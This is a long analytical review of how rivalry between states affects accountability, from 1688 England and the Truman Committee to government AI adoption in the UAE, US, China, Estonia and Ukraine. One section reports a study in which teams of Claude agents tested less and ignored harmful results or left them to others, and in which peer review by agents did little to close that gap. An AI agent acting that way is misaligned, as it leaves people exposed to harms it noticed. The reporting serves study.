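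The growth of the debt is better evidence for North and Weingast than the interest rates. A government that borrows many times more than before, during a major war, would normally have to pay much higher interest. Lenders may have trusted the new tax revenue, whatever they thought of the constitution. But Parliament had voted those taxes, so its consent was valuable to William either way. The critics' point about timing matters more for a government today. If accountability takes decades to lower the cost of borrowing, a minister who fears falling behind rivals this year may not wait for that benefit.

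### Parliaments and revenue in the rest of Europe

England could have been a lucky exception. *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* (Dincecco 2009) covers eleven countries. In this study, a country has limited government once its parliament has a lasting right to control the national budget every year, and it is centralised once the national government taxes the whole country at uniform rates.

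After allowing for wars, unrest and the growth of towns, Dincecco found that centralised countries raised more revenue per person than fragmented countries with absolute rulers. The difference was 22 to 25% for centralised countries with absolute rulers and 62 to 65% for those with limited government. Dincecco takes these percentages directly from logarithmic estimates, and the larger gap is closer to 90% when converted to an ordinary percentage. The strength of a country's enemies mattered much less. A country facing the largest enemy coalition in the data raised only about 7% more than one facing the smallest.

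Parliaments had reason to approve higher taxes once they could stop a king from wasting the money. But countries with limited government did not always collect more. Portugal had limited government and collected the least of the five smaller countries. Denmark did not have it for any lasting period before 1913 and collected about as much as Sweden, which did. Most of these countries centralised first and gained parliamentary control decades later, often after French armies had removed the old tax systems. Rivalry may have led quickly to centralised tax collection but only much later to accountability, if at all.

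The Dutch had a parliament during that interval, but it could do little to check King Willem I because, under the constitution of 1815, it approved most of the budget only once every ten years. Between votes, Willem spent heavily on the army, infrastructure and the monarchy, and hid the state of the finances. Debt rose above 200% of national income while Europe was mostly at peace. The public found out in 1839, parliament rejected the next ten-year budget, and Willem abdicated. A reform in 1840 introduced two-year budgets, and the constitution of 1848 made them annual.

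War also helped to create parliaments under some conditions. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2024), in *Window of Opportunity*, found that medieval monarchs established parliaments only after they had encouraged self-governing towns. War made a new parliament more likely, but only for a period after such towns appeared. In the formal model in *War and the Rise of Parliaments* (2022), a monarch gives way to parliament only while facing a threat to survival. The monarch's military strength must also be moderate, as must the overlap between the monarch's interests and the commercial elite's.

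Scholars who trace the modern state to the medieval Church also credit the Church with developing ideas of consent and representation before kings adopted them. Dincecco reviews their work in *New Perspectives on State Formation* and still thinks war mattered. The two views are fairly compatible, because a threatened king had more reason to bargain where towns and assemblies already knew how.

### Auditing a war while it was happening

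In 1940 and 1941, as Germany overran western Europe, the US Congress hastily voted more than $10.5 billion for defence. Harry Truman, then a little-known senator, toured military bases after hearing stories of mismanagement. He saw building materials going to ruin in the snow and hundreds of men "just standing around collecting their pay", according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. Contractors earned a fixed profit however inefficient they were. Senior officers opposed an investigation because a congressional committee had caused President Lincoln so much trouble in the Civil War, according to a history by the U.S. Senate. In March 1941 the Senate voted unanimously for one anyway, and gave Truman's committee seven members and $15,000.

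The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* describes the results of the committee's investigation. Senators visited nine army camps and found that most had cost more than planned. Construction at one Pennsylvania site cost over ten times the original estimate. A contract in Missouri called for 17 miles of railway to carry supplies to a building site, but the line could not be ready in time, so trucks carried everything. The army changed how it awarded contracts. Inspectors also told the committee about bad aircraft engines. Workers took apart three engines that were ready to ship and found that none was fit for an aeroplane. Some army officials called it "insubordination" to write to elected politicians about such problems.

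After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to close the Senate's Truman Committee. Its members replied that war made their work more urgent, and it stayed open. In 1948 the Senate turned it into a permanent subcommittee.

The Senate's historians credit the committee with saving taxpayers billions of dollars. They are praising their own institution and give no calculation, so the figure deserves some caution. Critics also accused the committee of avoiding complaints that military contractors discriminated against Black workers. In 1943 Truman dropped questions about a vast, unexplained project, the development of the atomic bomb, because Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to.

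Still, this is probably the best example of oversight that kept up with an emergency. It helped that the committee and the generals both wanted working engines. Finding faulty ones made the air force stronger, so it was hard to argue that audit was helping the enemy. Auditors of a benefits office cannot say their work strengthens the military, because wrongly refusing people benefits does not weaken it.

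### Civil rights and foreign opinion

In the late 1940s most Black Americans in the South could not vote, so they had little direct influence over Congress. The Cold War gave the federal government another reason to care how they were treated. Soviet propaganda publicised lynching and segregation while American diplomats were trying to win over newly independent countries in Asia and Africa. In December 1952 the Justice Department supported families challenging school segregation before the Supreme Court. It argued in its brief that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, and the government's Voice of America radio quickly broadcast the news abroad. The legal historian Mary Dudziak has argued that concern for the country's image abroad helped the civil rights movement.

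Foreign opinion was only one influence, and perhaps not the main one. Black lawyers had been winning cases against segregated universities since the 1930s, before the Cold War began, and Black voters in northern cities had become important to both parties. A government worried about its reputation can correct an injustice or silence the people who describe it, and the United States did some of both. In 1950 the State Department cancelled the passport of the Black singer Paul Robeson, who had been criticising American racism while abroad.

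### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned of a "garrison state", a society in which constant danger gives specialists in violence the most power. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* describes the wider fear of militarisation and regimentation at home. The Cold War seemed to provide ideal conditions for a garrison state.

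Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, asks why the United States did not become a garrison state. The book follows five tasks between 1945 and about 1961: raising money, raising manpower, making arms, doing military research and supporting the industries that defence relied on. In each, influential people proposed a stronger and more intrusive government than the country ended up with. For example, President Truman repeatedly asked for universal military training for young men, but Congress never put it into effect.

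Friedberg gives two main reasons. Power was divided between the president and Congress, which gave opponents many places to block a plan. Americans, including some of the highest officials, also distrusted central government. Friedberg thinks the result helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by keeping the American economy lively and the public willing to continue the rivalry.

A rival explanation is that nuclear weapons made a huge army unnecessary. Friedberg answers that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and responded very differently, and that Americans seriously considered nuclear strategies that would have needed a far stronger state. This is a good argument that the weapons alone didn't determine the American response, but they may still have made restraint much easier. Friedberg also accepts that the federal government grew a great deal. He calls himself an "unrepentant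 triumphalist" in one sense of the word, so his account of American institutions is likely to be favourable.

Those institutions protected some people better than others. Friedberg notes that many southern Democrats who wanted a weak federal government were also racists. Southern senators blocked strong civil rights bills until 1964. The divided system that helped prevent a garrison state also helped preserve segregation, even when the Cold War gave presidents a reason to end it.

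### What secrecy allowed

Intelligence agencies escaped most of these limits. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams. From 1956 to 1971, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran COINTELPRO, a programme to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. Congress had the legal power to investigate both programmes, but its members seldom asked about them, and some preferred not to know.

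Activists exposed COINTELPRO by burgling an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and sending its files to newspapers. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it required court orders for much of the domestic surveillance done to gather foreign intelligence.

The correction was real, but it did not prevent a similar problem later. After the attacks of September 2001, the government began to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Most of the public learned of this only in 2013, from documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, and Congress ended the programme in 2015. The telegram programme had lasted about 30 years, COINTELPRO 15 and the phone records programme 14. These cases count against the strongest version of the recovery claim, since Congress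 did regain some control, but each programme lasted much longer than an electoral term.

### When threats concentrate power

Statistical research on threats since the Second World War is mostly less encouraging than the English case. *Outside-In* (Gibler 2010) describes two steps by which an external threat can concentrate power. First, when a rival threatens a country's own territory, opposition politicians have strong reasons to support the leader. The leader then uses the lack of opposition to remove veto points, the institutions whose agreement a new policy needs. If those changes last, the leader can later push through policies unrelated to the threat.

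In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler tested whether territorial threat can end democracy altogether. They covered every democracy from 1946 to 2016 that had a contiguous neighbour, by land or otherwise, and estimated the threat to each country's territory, even when there was no open dispute. Democracies failed more often where the threat was high. They argue that such threats centralise power and also lead countries to keep large land armies, which add to the leader's power at home.

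The study accounts for uncertainty in its measure of threat and for other common causes of democratic failure, but the causation could still partly run the other way, because a leader who wants more power may pick a fight with a neighbour. The relationship is also only a tendency. India has disputed its borders with Pakistan since 1947 and has remained a democracy for nearly all of that time. Gibler and Tir (2010), in *Settled Borders and Regime Type*, acknowledge that earlier researchers had generally failed to show that peace leads to democracy, and suspect that those researchers confused the absence of fighting with real trust between neighbours. Threats may also affect established democracies less. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, argues that threats are more likely to change how much people value freedom and order in non-democracies, where leaders can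 exaggerate danger more easily.

This research is about threats to territory, which Gibler considers fundamentally different from other conflicts. A neighbouring state that pays tax refunds faster doesn't threaten territory, so the findings would apply to competition over AI only if leaders could persuade voters that falling behind was like losing territory.

England also faced a serious threat after 1688, when France supported James II's attempt to recover his throne, yet Parliament gained power. This was probably in large part because William III needed taxes and loans that he could get only through Parliament. Most modern leaders inherit a permanent tax system and can borrow against it, so they can use a crisis to ask for obedience without offering much in return.

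### What automated administration would change

Historians know these cases partly because they turned out to be important, so the cases can't show how often accountability survives rivalry. Four conditions seem to have helped it survive.

| Case | Rulers needed consent | Accountability improved performance | Overseers already had legal powers | There was time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England after 1688 | Yes, for taxes and loans | Yes, through cheaper credit, though perhaps slowly | Partly; Parliament had to win the right to audit | Yes |
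| Truman Committee | Yes, Congress voted the money | Yes, through better contracts and engines | Yes | Yes |
| Cold War civil rights | Only partly; most Black southerners could not vote | Yes, in diplomacy | Yes, in the courts | Yes, but change took decades |
| Secret surveillance | Hardly | Outsiders could not tell | Yes, but Congress rarely used them | Yes, but only after leaks |

When government administration is automated, a parliament can still summon a minister and a court can still overturn a decision. But the Dutch parliament under Willem I and the American Congress of the 1950s also had legal powers, and both failed to stop abuses for years.

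Accountability would still improve performance, but rulers may have little reason to care about the faults it uncovers. Lenders penalised English kings for bad behaviour, and a faulty aircraft engine would eventually have failed in flight. By contrast, a system that wrongly refuses benefits saves the government money until somebody proves the error. Tax offices and weapons buyers therefore have stronger reasons to welcome auditors than benefits offices do.

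The need for consent is more fragile. North and Weingast point out that in 1641, England lost the central administrative machinery that kings had used to override property rights. Many people opposed rebuilding even a small version because it could grow later. This helped stop Parliament from behaving like the kings it had restrained. Automated administration is similar machinery, and an agency can extend it to new tasks without hiring many more officials. Legislatures that lose bargaining power because software is cheap could regain some by approving each system for only a year at a time, as the Dutch parliament eventually did with the budget.

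Time is the condition that automation weakens most. Truman's committee could inspect a camp while it was being built and talk to inspectors who had handled the engines. An automated office may have few such people, although good logs could partly replace their testimony. Its software may also change faster than a committee can investigate it. If an agency adopted a new model every month, senators who investigated one for three months would report on a model the agency had already replaced at least twice.

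## Experiments on threat, delegation and human review

If software changes faster than a committee can investigate it, democratic control depends more on voters, who can insist on strict rules before a system starts work, and on the officials who check its decisions every day. Researchers have run experiments on both groups.

### Does talk of a race weaken support for rules?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test, published in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles: one urging the United States to stay ahead of China, one warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war, and one combining that warning with an appeal to use AI for the good of all humanity. Everyone then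 said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China.

The article about staying ahead had no clear effect. The plain warning about war lowered support for military investment, which was the only clear effect in six comparisons (three articles and two policies). GovAI reports a fall of 27%, but this is hard to interpret because people answered on a scale of agreement. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

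This result doesn't show that talk of a race is harmless, because even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning. Also, the questions were about weapons and diplomacy, so they can't show whether people would accept fewer audits of a tax office.

It may now be impossible to find a comparison group that hasn't heard of the AI race. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important. Pew also found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the US was, though many weren't sure. One more article may not change the mind of someone who already believes in the race, so an experiment could find no effect even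 if years of hearing about it had shifted opinion.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered American voters to choose between strict AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. Because every respondent in 2026 faced the same choice, the poll can't show whether mentioning China reduced support for rules.

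*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare policies whose features vary at random. Respondents in seven countries, including China, the United States and India, preferred safety to innovation in every area of use. This is good evidence of what people want from AI rules in general, but slower innovation is less serious than losing to a rival.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom saw positive messages about AI's effects on the environment. The messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Talk of an AI race could plausibly do the same. But people can find an argument convincing without changing their minds. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 Americans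 about government tests for AI that makes life-changing decisions, including decisions about welfare. Majorities of 59 to 69% found the arguments against such tests convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The researchers still concluded that people were more wary of unconstrained AI than of regulation.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Contrary to the paper's prediction, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses. Perhaps they wanted their own army to have something so dangerous, but a survey can't establish the reason.

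Researchers have also tested legislators, who have more influence over the rules than survey respondents do. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which American state legislators' offices received emails about AI policy. Stories raised engagement, such as clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, by 30% compared with basic information about the organisation that sent the emails. Some stories were about competition with China and others were about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, so the 30% doesn't isolate the effect of the stories about competition. Clicking a link also doesn't show whether a legislator wants stronger or weaker rules.

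An informal online experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, used a more relevant treatment. About half of its 42 participants first imagined being the American president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. But all the participants estimated the chance of cooperation rather than choosing a policy, and the sample was far too small to support firm conclusions.

These studies give little reason to think voters will demand weaker rules because a rival is ahead. If rivalry does loosen oversight, ministers and officials are probably more responsible than voters.

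### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Governments often promise that a person will check what the software recommends. That person may rely on the system more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice from it, which is called algorithm aversion.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied public-sector decisions in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people judged teachers using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they followed the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The same was true of the 904 people in the second experiment. They also followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

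The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. It took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against benefit claimants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful, in which case the effect may fade. The comparison with human experts also doesn't show whether officials reject bad advice, and they would be a weak safeguard if they accepted it from algorithms and people alike.

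*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the chance of switching by less than two percentage points.

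Some switches corrected wrong answers. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many may have been sensible to take advice. People with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. Reviewers who can do the task themselves seem to depend less on the machine, which is another reason for an agency to keep its experienced examiners.

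*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

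Training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, although the gap remained after the analysis adjusted for this. And they took the test three years after the public did, when people had more experience of AI.

Both groups seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is doubtful because the count appears to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 people each doing five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, would produce roughly 1,580 cases with advice of any kind, and the analysis contains 1,592.

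Both aircraft studies used advice prepared by the researchers, so they can't show how well a reviewer would check a language model's fluent explanation. A benefits officer usually has more than ten seconds, but also has a much longer file to read. The task also didn't test whether people notice what a system fails to flag. An official who reviews only the claims that software marks as doubtful won't see the ones it got wrong with high confidence.

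Better AI may make human review harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people were more likely to rely too much on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Total errors could still fall, because a better system makes fewer of them, but a reviewer who has approved a long run of correct decisions may be poorly prepared to catch a wrong one.

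### When AI agents check each other

An agency short of reviewers might ask AI agents to do the checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents using the same model on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. None of the tasks were government work, and all the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In one software task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, and no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a team did, with a manager dividing the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the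 teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. In the other software task, which was to build a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A test on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

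Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than agents working alone. They tended to stay within their own assignments, and when they found a harmful result they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to another agent. After accounting for testing, discovery of harmful results and attempted repairs, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrinks from 24 points to 4. The evidence that these behaviours explain the gap is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random and used a Claude model to identify them. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

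Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help. Having agents review each other's work did little to close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. The manager could also write a document explaining what safety required.

| Change to the team | Average gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
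|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 |

The consulting tasks gave a similar result for Claude Opus 4.1. Another Claude model rated its teams' proposals as less ethical than a single agent's, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. For most newer models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller even without an ethics lead.

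A benefits office could have the same problem if one agent read the medical records, another checked income and a third wrote the letter. Each could do its part correctly while nobody asked whether the claimant should have received the money. A safety lead might catch this, but the agency would still need a person who is accountable for the result.

### An experiment on officials that is still missing

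No experiment appears to have told officials that a rival state had automated and then measured how much oversight they chose. A useful one would recruit managers from tax and benefits agencies and give them all the same file on a proposed AI system, including its cost and known error rate. It would randomly assign one of four briefings:

- the file alone, with no mention of other countries
- a report that a friendly country has adopted the system and saved money
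- a report that a rival has adopted it and saved the same amount
- a warning that the agency's own budget will shrink

Managers would then decide how long to run a pilot, how many examiners to keep, whether to guarantee appeals to a person and whether to publish error rates. If the friendly country's success changed their choices as much as the rival's did, they would be learning or imitating rather than responding to rivalry. Their response to the budget warning would show how strong a purely domestic pressure is by comparison.

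The experiment would need a large sample. If 40% of managers would shorten the pilot without news of a rival and 50% would do so with it, researchers would need about 390 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require about 1,560 managers, somewhat more than the number of civil servants in the Dutch study.

In a further stage, experienced examiners would review claims containing planted errors, using the time and staff the managers had chosen. If managers who heard about a rival chose shorter pilots but the examiners still caught just as many errors, rivalry would have sped up adoption without widening the oversight gap.

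## What governments say and do as they adopt AI

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence is what governments already adopting AI announce, what they buy and what their offices use. Their stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because the need to keep up with other countries sounds better in a speech than a lack of money for staff.

### The United Arab Emirates wants to be first

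In April 2026 the UAE announced that it would move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. It wants the systems to make decisions and carry them out on their own. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said his government would be the first in the world to do this on a large scale, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Until the deadline, the government will judge ministers and agency heads partly on how fast they adopt the systems.

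The official reasons were lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. In May the minister of cabinet affairs added another, the ability to "keep pace with global change" (Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, 2026). Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, came closest to describing pressure from rivals. He told a retreat of more than 400 ministers and officials that early adopters were poised to lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness, and that governments that fell behind risked a widening "capability gap" (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*). His claim resembles McBride's argument that capable, AI-enabled offices will make states more powerful.

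But a government that automates first can't be following a rival that has already done so. The UAE may still be competing, by trying to get ahead of rivals it expects to automate soon. It may also value being first for its own sake. It appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and still publicises this. Al Olama's remark about rankings fits both motives, since a high ranking impresses investors and is a source of pride for governments.

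By the end of November, seven months into the programme, the government had done a great deal of organising. In May it launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. According to official descriptions, these mostly help staff; the customer service agent, for example, finds information for the person who answers the customer. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes a later order giving each entity 90 days to complete a "full agentic AI service launch", although the last phase of that launch is planning the implementation. In September the government introduced an AI adviser to the Cabinet. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026) describes the adviser as a way to make decisions faster and more accurate. Two weeks later Abu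 Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting using an agentic AI platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

In late November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, and the government named 17 partners for it. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government wants to train 80,000 employees, at least halve the time its operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%. The 90% target is hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy will be measured. The headline target of 50% is also hard to interpret, because a ministry could convert its simplest processes and leave the difficult ones alone.

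Each UAE minister heads a team that sets the ministry's targets and chooses the indicators for evaluating its shift to AI agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A minister whose assessment depends on speed has a reason to choose indicators that reward it. Aletihad (2026) reports that one target is to make complex decisions ten times faster, and that internal audit is among the operations the government plans to move to agents. The safeguards include a phased rollout with continuing assessment, and *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes an "Agent Control Tower" that both AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously. All of these checks seem to be within the executive. The Federal National Council, the UAE's closest equivalent to a parliament, is advisory, and the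 rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members.

The UAE therefore shows how quickly an ambitious government can reorganise itself around AI. It can't show that doing so weakens democratic control, because the country had little democratic control to begin with. Its citizens also had limited leverage as taxpayers long before the government adopted AI, because the state has oil wealth and collects no personal income tax.

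### The United States keeps a list

The United States has much more democratic control to lose. It also publishes an inventory of how its agencies use AI. The 2025 edition, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

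US federal agencies' use of AI grew less in 2025 than the reported counts suggest. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, because they use different totals for 2024. NASA's count alone rose from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting more than its behaviour. Without NASA, the Brookings figure falls to about 50%. Counting uses also gives a chatbot that drafts emails the same weight as a system that helps to decide thousands of claims.

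Brookings finds that both the Trump and Biden administrations wanted agencies to adopt AI for national competitiveness and security as well as better services. The web page for OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* describes the inventory as a demonstration of "American leadership in AI". But the uses it lists look mostly domestic, such as summarising patients' records, answering veterans' phone calls and processing benefits. None of these seems to have become urgent because of China's progress.

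The administration's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's software is also hard to reconcile with a race to adopt AI as fast as possible. Agencies had listed 25 uses of AI that involved the company's Claude when the order came. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration may have had military reasons for the order, but civilian offices also lost a leading supplier.

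The inventory is inconclusive, though, because it may omit the uses of AI where rivalry between states probably matters most. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report theirs, and other agencies can leave out national security uses.

Agencies labelled 445 of the listed uses "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the main basis for an important decision or action. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of them. For such uses, agencies must report how they tested the system, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of this information. An agency may have done the tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't tell. Agencies decided that another 110 uses that looked high-impact were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler,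 a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it is often very hard to determine whether AI is the principal basis when software informs a human. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), plans to monitor agencies' use of AI and hire AI experts between 2027 and 2032, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). That is slow for a technology whose suppliers release new models every few months, and GAO also needs agencies to cooperate. It spent 18 months investigating how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had handled data at six agencies.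 Four gave it incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the VA did not engage with it, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026). Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The audit was about access to data, not AI, but the VA has nearly half of the government's high-impact uses of AI.

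AI can also strengthen the president's control over agencies while other kinds of control weaken. Parts of the Department of Health and Human Services use it to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders. A senior OMB official has suggested using it more widely to keep agencies in line with the president's intent. Because voters elect the president, this is a form of democratic control. But Congress funds those grants, and it has no comparable tool for checking that agencies spend the money as it intended.

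### China, Estonia and Ukraine

China is the rival that American officials usually have in mind, but its recent government AI projects look rather like those of other countries. The Futian district of Shenzhen has 70 "AI employees" built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 240 kinds of task. They have cut the time spent reviewing official documents by 90%, according to Sina's *深圳70名“AI数智员工”上岗* (2026). A subdistrict in Shanghai helped to develop an agent that answers residents' spoken questions and shows them maps of local services, according to People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026). The national tax authority has made AI the "core driver" of 16 measures to simplify tax payments (China Daily's *China taps AI for tax system modernization drive* (2026)). These measures are part of a yearly campaign for easier tax services, now in its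 thirteenth year, which began long before worries about an AI race.

All three reports are promotional, and two come from state media. They are decent evidence of what Chinese officials want to be known for, but poor evidence of how well the systems work. Futian makes a human "guardian" responsible for each of its AI employees, which is a real check on errors. But the guardian answers to the district government, and neither the courts nor the press is independent of the Communist Party.

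Estonia is preparing to control AI agents before they become common. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, approved a plan to give agents their own identity codes. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, reports that the government wants the codes because a person who uses an agent for an online task may currently have to give it access to everything. An agent with its own code would have only limited powers, which its owner could control (The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026)). The government could also track decisions that AI systems make, according to Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*.

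*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), an essay of personal reflections by an Estonian specialist in digital government, explains that the plan only extends the country's existing system for letting one person act for another. Some newspapers had misread the plan as giving bots legal rights. A government spokesman said that much work remained before Estonia could issue the first code (ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026)). The codes are for agents that act for people and companies, so they would help an auditor find out which agent filed a claim, but not whether a government agency's own software was right to refuse it.

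Estonia also says it will be the first country to do this, so wanting to be first can lead governments to adopt safeguards as well as to move quickly.

Ukraine faces far more pressure from a rival than any of these countries. Its government app, Diia, dates from 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion. During the war the government added services such as claims for damaged homes, and it now runs a chat assistant, Diia.AI, that carries out some services (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026, *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*). Ukraine can't hold national elections under martial law, and the presidential election due in 2024 did not take place. Voters have therefore lost their usual way to punish a government for bad services. Parliament has continued to sit, and journalists and courts still work, though under wartime limits.

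Ukraine's faster automation and its suspended elections had separate causes. Martial law stopped the elections, and would have done so even if every office still used paper. The new services met needs that the war created, such as helping people whose homes Russian missiles had hit. Those needs can explain the services without assuming that Ukraine was matching Russian software. War can therefore speed up digital government without the mechanism in the pressure claim, in which a rival's adoption forces others to follow.

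### How online government spread before AI

The earlier move of government information and services onto the internet offers better evidence that competition matters. In *Testing the Development and Diffusion of E-Government and E-Democracy* (2011), Lee, Chang and Berry studied 131 countries and concluded that economic competition and learning from other governments both helped to spread online services. Online tools for political participation depended more on domestic conditions, such as democratisation and pressure from citizens.

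If that pattern holds for AI, competition could spread automated services without spreading the means to challenge them, because investors may notice fast permits but have less reason to ask about appeals. However, a statistical link across countries can't easily separate competition from learning, since governments tend to study the countries they compete with. The parallel with AI is also limited because an agent that can reject applications has much more power over people than a website that publishes forms.

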